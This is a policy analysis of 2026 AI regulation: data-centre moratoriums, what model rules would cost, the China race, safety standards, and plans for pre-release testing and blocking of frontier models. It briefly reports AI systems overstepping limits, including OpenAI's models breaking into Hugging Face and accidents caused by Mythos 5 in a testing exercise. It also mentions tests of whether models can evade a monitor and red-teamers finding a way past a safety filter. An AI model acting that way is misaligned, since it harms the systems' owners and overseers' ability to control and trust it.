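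Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. New York then became the first state to impose one. Its legislature approved a package of restrictions in June that included a one-year halt (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order that stops state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more. Developers had already asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid by May, according to the law firm Linklaters. Many legislators consider the order too weak, and a stricter bill was on its way to the governor at the start of December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). In the same week, Washington State's governor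 backed tighter rules, while environmental campaigners there pushed for a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

The main proposal to make building depend on safety is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would halt construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passed comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers. A national pause would stop developers from avoiding local pauses by moving nearby. The AI Now Institute mentions a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi. But a national pause could still send construction abroad, and it would leave existing data centres running. Developers could keep training frontier models in them by giving less capacity to customers.

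Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026), thinks people who fear extinction worry too much about the side effects of halting construction. He compares a crisis to cancer, in which patients accept chemotherapy even though they lose their hair and suffer other side effects. This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts disaster and then rejects every inconvenient remedy. But doctors give chemotherapy because it attacks the tumour, and a halt to construction would reduce the danger from AI only if it slowed the development of dangerous models or forced Congress to pass good safety laws. Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, argue that governments still need to hold the companies accountable.

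### What model rules would cost

If rules on AI models were very expensive, they would slow the build-out no matter how clearly the law separated them from rules on building. The blogger Scott Alexander made a rough estimate of the cost in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The post considers California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by Dean Ball. By his account, all three would require much the same things of the largest developers: publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

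Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and Alexander guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips whose location the government can verify, which safety advocates are likely to ask for next.

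These are one blogger's guesses, and the percentages are low mainly because training costs so much. For a developer that spent $250 million on training, $25 million of tests would add 10%, which is a good reason to exempt smaller companies. For the largest companies, the direct cost could be several times Alexander's figure and still hardly affect construction. Five of them together were expected to invest at least $800 billion in 2026, and $25 million is about 0.003% of that.

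The more serious objection is that compliance takes time. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5% of the staff, but the department slows the business by much more, because other people have to wait for its answers. The essay also warns that rules tend to grow, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the 2001 attacks. Some of Astral Codex Ten's readers thought 1% was far too low for the later demands. One argued that verifying the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres.

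Delays to data centres and delays to models cost different amounts. Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt campus contains roughly $5.5 billion of computing equipment. If the equipment lasts four years, each month without power wastes about $114 million, more than four times Alexander's testing budget. During a safety test, the developer can still use its chips to serve customers or train the next model. A month's delay does lose the developer a month's sales of the new model, and a power to block releases might make investors more cautious about paying for data centres. Model rules can therefore slow the build-out by reducing revenue, but a test with a firm deadline would slow it much less than one that could drag on.

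### Would safety rules hand the lead to China?

The usual objection to American safety rules is that China would not have to follow them and would get ahead. Alexander replies that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers a lead of one to two years. If rules raise the cost of training by 2%, the advantage falls from ten times to about 9.8 times.

We can turn that into time. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of *L*, an increase of *c* in training costs uses up

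*L* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

A 2% increase in cost works out to a delay of three to six days. A 10% increase, which Alexander accepts as a possible error in his estimate, works out to two to four weeks. But if the government held every new model for a month before release, the delay would be a month, whatever the test cost. These delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next as long as the developer could keep training during the hold. A legislature worried about China should therefore care more about how long a test takes than about its price.

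Alexander also thinks the objection is misplaced, because rules for a handful of frontier developers would barely affect the competition with China. He says China expects to stay a little behind on models and to win by using them more widely in factories, drones and public services. Colorado's AI Act might have more effect, because it requires schools, hospitals and small businesses to assess the AI they use for discrimination. He thinks chip exports matter far more to the balance between the two countries than any safety bill. Some safety rules might help America, since security that stops a model from escaping also makes the model harder for spies to steal.

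Strange Loop Canon accepts most of these points but argues that China probably won't be content to follow. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly when it sees a strategic opening. The essay also argues that Chinese progress probably doesn't depend much on theft, which would reduce the benefit of better security.

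In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for a lead in AI that can disappear quickly. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research on this is about environmental regulation. His point about short leads also supports his opponents' case, because a country with a small lead can lose it through a small delay.

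How much a small delay matters depends on how fast AI improves. If progress stays gradual, being a month late is a commercial nuisance. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a month might decide who gets superintelligence first, and the China objection is strongest in that case. But an untested model would also be most dangerous then, to the country that built it as well as to everyone else, and a month's lead is worth little if that country can't control the model.

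### Faster permits in return for security

The government could also attach safety conditions to its support for the build-out. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster construction, proposed "Special Compute Zones". These would be areas, often on federal land, where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, the companies would have to protect their models and other important technology from foreign spies.

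Racing to build AI first discourages companies from spending on security and other precautions. If only secure companies get fast permits, security helps them get ahead. Fast permits are valuable enough for this to work because they bring power sooner. IFP estimates that the yearly cost of electricity is about 5% of the yearly cost of the hardware it runs, so a company would pay much more for power to get it a year earlier.

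IFP's conditions concern theft, so they would not stop a developer from keeping its model secure and then releasing it with dangerous abilities. The government could add a testing condition, for example a lease term requiring CAISI to examine any frontier model trained on the site. But a developer could avoid that condition by training on private land or abroad, whereas a law about models could apply wherever they were trained. Officials who had promised to deliver the zones might also be slow to punish a tenant, a conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission also had.

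The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also ties construction to safety, but does so by blocking construction until the safety laws exist. This would put more pressure on the industry to accept those laws. It would also punish companies that already have excellent safeguards, and give people who simply dislike data centres a reason to stop Congress from ever passing a safety law.

### Would safety rules make data centres more welcome?

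Some supporters of safety rules hope the rules will also make the public more willing to accept data centres. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. People can easily agree to "guardrails" when the question mentions no drawbacks, so the 91% doesn't show support for any particular law.

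Opinion on data centres depends on the question. In a poll for Politico, reported by The New Republic, 37% supported them and 28% opposed them, with Republicans clearly in favour and Democrats narrowly against. When Heatmap, a climate news site, asked about a data centre being built, 44% were in favour, fewer than for a gas plant or a nuclear reactor. These polls date from 2025 and early 2026. By July, NOTUS wrote that Americans overwhelmingly opposed data centres in their own communities.

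None of this shows that a safety law would reduce opposition to local data centres. It might if people object because they fear AI, as Amodei suspects, but not if they object to noise and electricity bills, as Pethokoukis thinks most of them do. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample whether they would accept a local data centre, and asking the other half the same question after telling them that the government tests every frontier model before release.

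New York is a weaker test. The state had adopted the RAISE Act months before Hochul stopped issuing permits, and the law did not noticeably calm opposition to data centres. But it had not yet taken effect, and few of the protesters are likely to have heard of it.

Some members of Congress are trying to pursue both aims. Two Democrats and a Republican are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and one of them, George Whitesides of California, told Newsweek that choosing between doing nothing and banning AI is "a false choice". He is right that the law permits something in between. But whether his constituents would then welcome a data centre may depend more on who pays for the power lines.

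## Safety standards: what counts as safe enough, and who decides

A safety standard is a stated test or practice that people can use to judge whether a model or its developer is acceptable. The word "guardrails" does not specify what a model would have to pass. "Take care with dangerous models" is not a standard, because even the most reckless developer could claim to follow it and nobody could prove otherwise.

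### Method, result and process

A building code can prescribe a method of fire protection, such as stairwell doors of solid timber at least 44 millimetres thick. It can require a result, such as doors that hold back a fire for 30 minutes, whatever the material. Or it can require a management process, in which the owner puts someone in charge of fire safety, reviews the risks every year and keeps records.

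An inspector can check compliance with a method rule using a ruler, but the rule goes out of date when somebody invents a better door. A result rule lets builders use new designs, but it works only if a laboratory can burn a sample and time it. A process rule helps when nobody knows the best method and nobody can measure the result. However, an owner can hold every required meeting, file every record and still create a fire hazard by storing paint thinner under the stairs.

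AI standards so far are mostly about process. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, published the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system covering governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. The standard applies to what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, and doesn't set a maximum level of danger for frontier models.

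Standards for how to test AI systems are beginning to appear too. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) mentions voluntary guidance from two international standards bodies on "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is an example of a result standard. According to the law firm Cooley, it covers systems designed for the purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lack reasonable safeguards. An inspector can test a system by trying to get it to make the images. For catastrophic risks such as an engineered epidemic, testing can't mean waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens, so a result standard has to use a substitute, usually the model's score on a test of some ability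 that the catastrophe would require.

### How a safety framework works

Developers have built their own standards, called safety frameworks, around such tests. A safety framework is a written plan for finding and controlling the worst risks of a developer's models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

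The basic idea is a conditional promise. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which specified safeguards become necessary, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards, checks that they work, and then decides whether to go ahead. A model below the threshold needs no added safeguards, so the developer has little extra to do until the danger appears.

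The developer also makes the promise before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it is easier to be honest about what would be too dangerous. But a company can change a framework it wrote itself. Anthropic loosened some of its commitments in 2026, and GovAI judged that, on balance, this was better than keeping promises the company would not follow in practice.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case requires more of an AI developer than a threshold test, which can show that a model lacks one dangerous ability. The developer has to explain why the whole arrangement is safe, including the safeguards, the security and the people who will have access,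 so missing evidence is easier to spot. But the developer chooses the evidence and wants a particular conclusion, so a safety case is of little use unless a competent reviewer looks for flaws in it.

### A cyberattack threshold worked through

METR has published a template for these frameworks. Its sample threshold for cyber offence is a model that can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own. A developer could, for example, make this concrete by committing not to release a model without extra safeguards if it can take over a typical hospital's computer network without human help.

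Basing the threshold on a hospital is a judgement. A threshold based on a badly secured home router would cover nearly every recent model, while one based on a central bank might cover none until smaller institutions had suffered a great deal of damage.

The developer then builds a simulated hospital network and has the model attack it. A real hospital has security staff who might notice the intrusion, but it also has forgotten old machines and employees who click on malicious links, so the simulation could be harder or easier to attack than a real network. The developer must also decide how much help to give the model. The attackers whom Britain's cyber agency saw in autumn 2026 combined cheap models with security-testing software. A developer that gives its model no tools and an hour to work is testing a weaker system than criminals would use.

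Suppose the model fails in all 20 attempts. This sounds reassuring, but a model with a true success rate *p* fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. So 20 failures don't rule out that success rate with much confidence, and an attacker with that rate who tried ten similar hospitals would have a 78% chance of getting into at least one. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row. Even that assumes the model performed at its full ability and that real hospitals resemble the one in the test.

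Now suppose the model succeeds three times in 20, and the developer decides that this reaches the threshold, though it could have interpreted the threshold as success half the time. Under the framework, the developer must add a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, identity checks for security professionals who need an exception, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The developer hires testers, who find one way past the filter in 200 hours of trying. The developer closes it, but there may be others, and thousands of users could spend far more time looking for them.

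Numerical estimates can narrow the decision, but somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that can break into hospital computer systems would also help hospitals find their own flaws, so refusing to release it would deprive them of that help. The developer could limit access to trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but there is no formula for how many hospital break-ins would outweigh the benefit.

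A safety threshold that applies only at release also doesn't protect against accidents during testing, such as those Mythos 5 caused in the British institute's exercise.

### The European route

The EU has gone furthest in turning company frameworks into a legal duty. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties are vague, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

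The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to write a safety framework. Before putting a model on the market, they must also identify its risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards and repeat the process. The framework must include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that reaches the next tier of risk, which gives regulators some warning. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four dangers that every signatory must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

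The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. Each developer sets and justifies its own thresholds, so two companies could tolerate very different levels of risk and both follow the Code. This makes it mainly a process standard rather than a result standard. CSET still considers it much more rigorous than what companies were doing before.

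Signing the Code also gives less legal protection than CSET suggests. CSET writes that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply with the Act. Under the Act, that presumption comes from following harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from bodies like CEN and CENELEC. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a standard must appear in the EU's Official Journal before it can give this presumption. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has instead promised to trust the Code's signatories more and to send non-signatories more requests for information.

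Late standards have already delayed part of the Act. Companies with high-risk systems complained that they couldn't show compliance with standards that didn't exist, so in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties in a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It left the rules for general-purpose models alone. Cooley gives these dates:

| Rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
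| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and examine models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

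*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Without such checks, a false declaration might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

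### Regulating the model, the use or the company

The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter, but warned that the Act's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. This problem comes from using a property of the model to decide whom the law covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the law should instead cover large AI companies. Dean Ball wrote the paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House.

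Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that became much better at mathematics and coding by using more compute when it answered a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects and was almost certainly trained with less compute than the usual American threshold of 10^26 operations. Training compute is also becoming harder to count. If one model produces the training data for another, a regulator has to decide whether to include the compute used to produce the data. If a covered model discovers a design that lets its successor train with far less compute, the successor might fall outside the law. Legislatures could settle such questions, but states might do so differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

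A law could apply only to models with proven dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them.

Regulating uses of AI works reasonably well where the harm depends on the setting, but it has its own problems. The AI Act takes this approach for its high-risk category, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page illustrates with exam scoring, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write them, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. And if training has made a model deceptive, its users will usually be the least able to detect it.

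Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to this year. Because it would apply to the developer as a whole, it could address risks from the company's conduct, such as poor protection of secret training methods, staff who might sabotage safety systems, and internal use of powerful models. It could also address combinations of models that might be much more dangerous together, such as a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weak model that knows a lot about them. American law often regulates banks as institutions for a similar reason. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

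A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious among so few developers. But they admit they have no very good answer to the danger that cheap models from smaller companies will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The use of cheap open models in attacks during 2026 strengthens this objection. Rules for the largest developers could help governments anticipate what cheaper models might do later, but wouldn't restrain those models.

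California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold for models and places extra duties on developers with high revenue. Spending seems a better measure than revenue, because a laboratory that raised $5 billion and sold nothing would fall below a revenue threshold even if it were building the most dangerous model.

### What nobody can yet measure

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines each provision of the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The law would require developers to evaluate their models for cyberattack, weapons and loss-of-control risks, and for progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan objects that researchers have not agreed on how to test for any of these, even cyberattack and weapons. The proposal also never defines "severe risk", although the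 term determines what companies must evaluate, which whistleblowers the law would protect and when companies would be liable.

Legislators can fix a missing definition by choosing one, as California did in SB 53. That definition has odd consequences, but a court can apply it. Agreeing on a definition may still take a long time. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

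Voting on a safety standard can't supply the test needed to apply it, and that test doesn't exist yet. Researchers can measure parts of the problem. METR's time horizons are relevant to self-improvement, and the UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can evade a monitor, which is relevant to loss of control. But faster coding doesn't guarantee faster research, and a model that can evade a monitor in a test may never try to elsewhere. Nobody knows what score on either test should prompt a regulator to act.

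*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty further back, to analysts' inability to list the disasters frontier AI might cause, let alone estimate their probabilities. Regulators assessing a new drug, by contrast, know that it might damage the liver, what liver damage looks like, and how to count the patients who suffer it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems for this.

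Carpenter and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. For AI, one team would write disaster scenarios in similar detail, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost. This would probably uncover risks that nobody had thought to test for. The probabilities would still be guesses, though, and the underwriters would lack the regular supply of accidents that motor insurers use to correct their estimates.

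The missing tests also affect the order in which Congress should act. Khan warns that Congress could preempt state laws immediately but would need years to build the measurements a federal law depends on. In the meantime, there might be no working rules.

### Who should write the standards

Whoever designs the test for a danger largely decides what counts as dangerous. Developers know the most about their models and can revise a framework in weeks, but they also lose money when their own standard stops a release. CSET cites reviews from before the Code took effect that found hardly any companies had defined an acceptable level of risk.

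Standards bodies consult more widely, but they are slow. CEN and CENELEC published their first standard for the AI Act almost two years after the Act came into force, even though they had tried to hurry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time but gives up some of the scrutiny that makes these bodies worth using.

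In the United States, CAISI could draw on classified intelligence about weapons and hackers that no company has. But it would need experts from the laboratories, which pay far more, and OpenAI's proposal would have it develop its methods with developers, using measurements they supply. Khan thinks industry could then shape a standard that carries the government's name, and proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. If the standards were binding, CAISI would also have to consult the public before changing them, which would protect against capture but somewhat slow the changes. Kraus points out that when the Trump administration gave CAISI its present name in 2025, it also gave it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That job may make it awkward for CAISI to fail an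 American company's model.

Ball's licensed private regulators could pay staff better than the government does and would have to keep up with the technology to win business. But if developers choose their regulator, a lenient one will attract customers, much as credit-rating agencies before 2008 had reason to please the banks that paid them. The government could prevent this by holding the private regulators to a measurable result. Doing so for loss of control and self-improvement would require tests that don't exist.

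The European Code had a fifth kind of author, outside experts appointed by a public body. They finished in nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society, and recommended regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. This is probably the best model so far for writing tests and procedures quickly. The Code's main fault is that it let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

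Technical experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone hack a hospital, but they have no special authority to decide how many such attacks the public should tolerate. A legislature should set that limit, even if only crudely. A public body could then write the tests and revise them publicly, using evidence from developers, who would remain free to choose their own safeguards. There is no agreed test for loss of control, so the best standard available for now is a required process in which the developer makes a safety case and the government employs people skilled enough to find its flaws.

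## Testing before release and the power to block it

A government can write a good safety standard and still lack the power to block the release of a model that fails it. In the first half of June 2026, the White House, two members of Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for overseeing frontier models. The plans differ most over who should make the final decision on whether a model can be released.

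### Four strengths of oversight

Suppose a developer has finished a model that could give a novice real help making a virus, and wants to launch it in three weeks. What happens next depends on how strong the government's oversight is.

If developers can choose whether to let government experts test their models, careful developers will tend to accept and careless ones to decline. The experts will then mostly test the models that need it least.

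If testing is mandatory but the tester has no veto, the government can learn of a danger but can't stop the developer from launching. The rule still has some force, because a developer that ignored a published warning about a virus would lose customers and strengthen the case of anyone who later sued it. These risks are least likely to deter a developer that is short of money or about to be beaten by a competitor.

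An agency with blocking power can stop, delay or reverse a model's launch. Reversal works only while the developer controls the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open model once people have downloaded the weights. Blocking power therefore has little effect on open models unless the government can use it before release.

The strongest form of oversight requires a developer to get a licence before starting development. An American utility, for example, needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a reactor. Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability, but none of the plans described here includes such a licence.

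A ban on release can be weaker than it sounds. Some rules forbid developers to release a model that failed testing, but others forbid only the release of untested models. Under the second kind of rule, a developer could still release a model that had been tested and failed.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the framework, no matter how much it helped people make biological viruses.

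Participating developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public release may come weeks or months after that. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Neither version of the order can be used to create a mandatory licence or preclearance, although some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

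The arrangement makes sense as a way to get models like Mythos Preview to defenders before criminals have them. In the fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House describes the voluntary approach as a way to protect national security without burdening innovators. But the order does little to keep a dangerous model off the market, because a developer can refuse to take part, or take part and ignore the government's findings.

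The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank. Outsiders therefore can't check what developers have agreed to or whether the government treats them all alike.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, dated the same day as the executive order, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier models that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which would give companies that sell to the government another reason to cooperate.

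Two conditions weaken the requirement. It would begin only when CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and the blueprint does not say who would decide this. CAISI would also have to finish testing by a legal deadline, but OpenAI does not suggest how long that should be. If CAISI ran late because it lacked staff or hardware, or because of "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. "Other constraints" could include a delay the developer caused by giving CAISI poor access. A legislature could fix this by counting the time allowed for testing only from when CAISI had working access to the finished model.

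Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later, alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards. The framework is more cautious. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would regularly have to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and the evaluator would then publish a review.

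Anthropic presents the power to block a release as a set of options for legislators. An agency could act if a developer had not completed a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

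The framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a launch, and the dangerous finding has to concern a model "as deployed". The developer would probably launch the model that helps people make viruses, the evaluator would review it, and the agency would then restrict it or block the next one. This is more like grounding an aircraft already in service than certifying it beforehand, and restricting an open model after launch would be too late. A legislature that wanted what Amodei describes would have to add a rule that no covered model may go on sale until an evaluator has reported on it.

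### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework. They would also have to report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Private "independent verification organisations", licensed by CAISI, would judge whether the frameworks were adequate and whether developers followed them.

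A developer that broke the publication and reporting rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. An injunction might hold back a model whose developer had not filed its report, but the summary mentions no power to stop a model because it is dangerous. The maximum fine would also be a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. It comes to $365 million a year, which is 73% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.7% for one with $50 billion in revenue. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by raising penalties with a company's worldwide revenue.

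In July, the two sponsors and four colleagues turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. A licensed verifier would judge whether very large developers' safeguards were good enough.

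Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is sensible, but Jones's models of growth and extinction show how much the result depends on the assumptions, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models if better training methods made them dangerous. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities might make sense in that case.

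The bill includes an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that another House bill from the same month, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

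*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a stronger rule in September. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had published no text.

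An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It would forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would have no veto over deployment, because a developer would comply by taking part and handing over what the department asked for, whether or not its model passed the tests.

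| Plan | Strength | Who or what it covers | Tester | Timing | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Voluntary sharing | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None | Signed 2 June 2026; framework unpublished |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Mandatory testing, no veto | More than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Takes part before deployment | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |
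| OpenAI's blueprint | Mandatory testing, no veto | "Most capable" models, no figure | CAISI | Before release, with a deadline of unstated length | No figure | Company proposal, 2 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Mandatory assessment, no veto | More than $500 million in revenue | Licensed private verifiers | Report due by deployment | Up to $1 million a day; injunctions | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
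| FRONTIER Act | Mandatory assessment, emergency block | More than 10^26 operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | Licensed private verifiers | Yearly audit | Suspension or limits in an emergency | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | Blocking power, as an option | More than 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research a year | Independent evaluators | Risk report every six months | Fines that rise with revenue; ban on further models | Company proposal, 10 June 2026 |
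| Senate draft | Blocking power | Most advanced models, no figure | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No text by mid-September 2026 |

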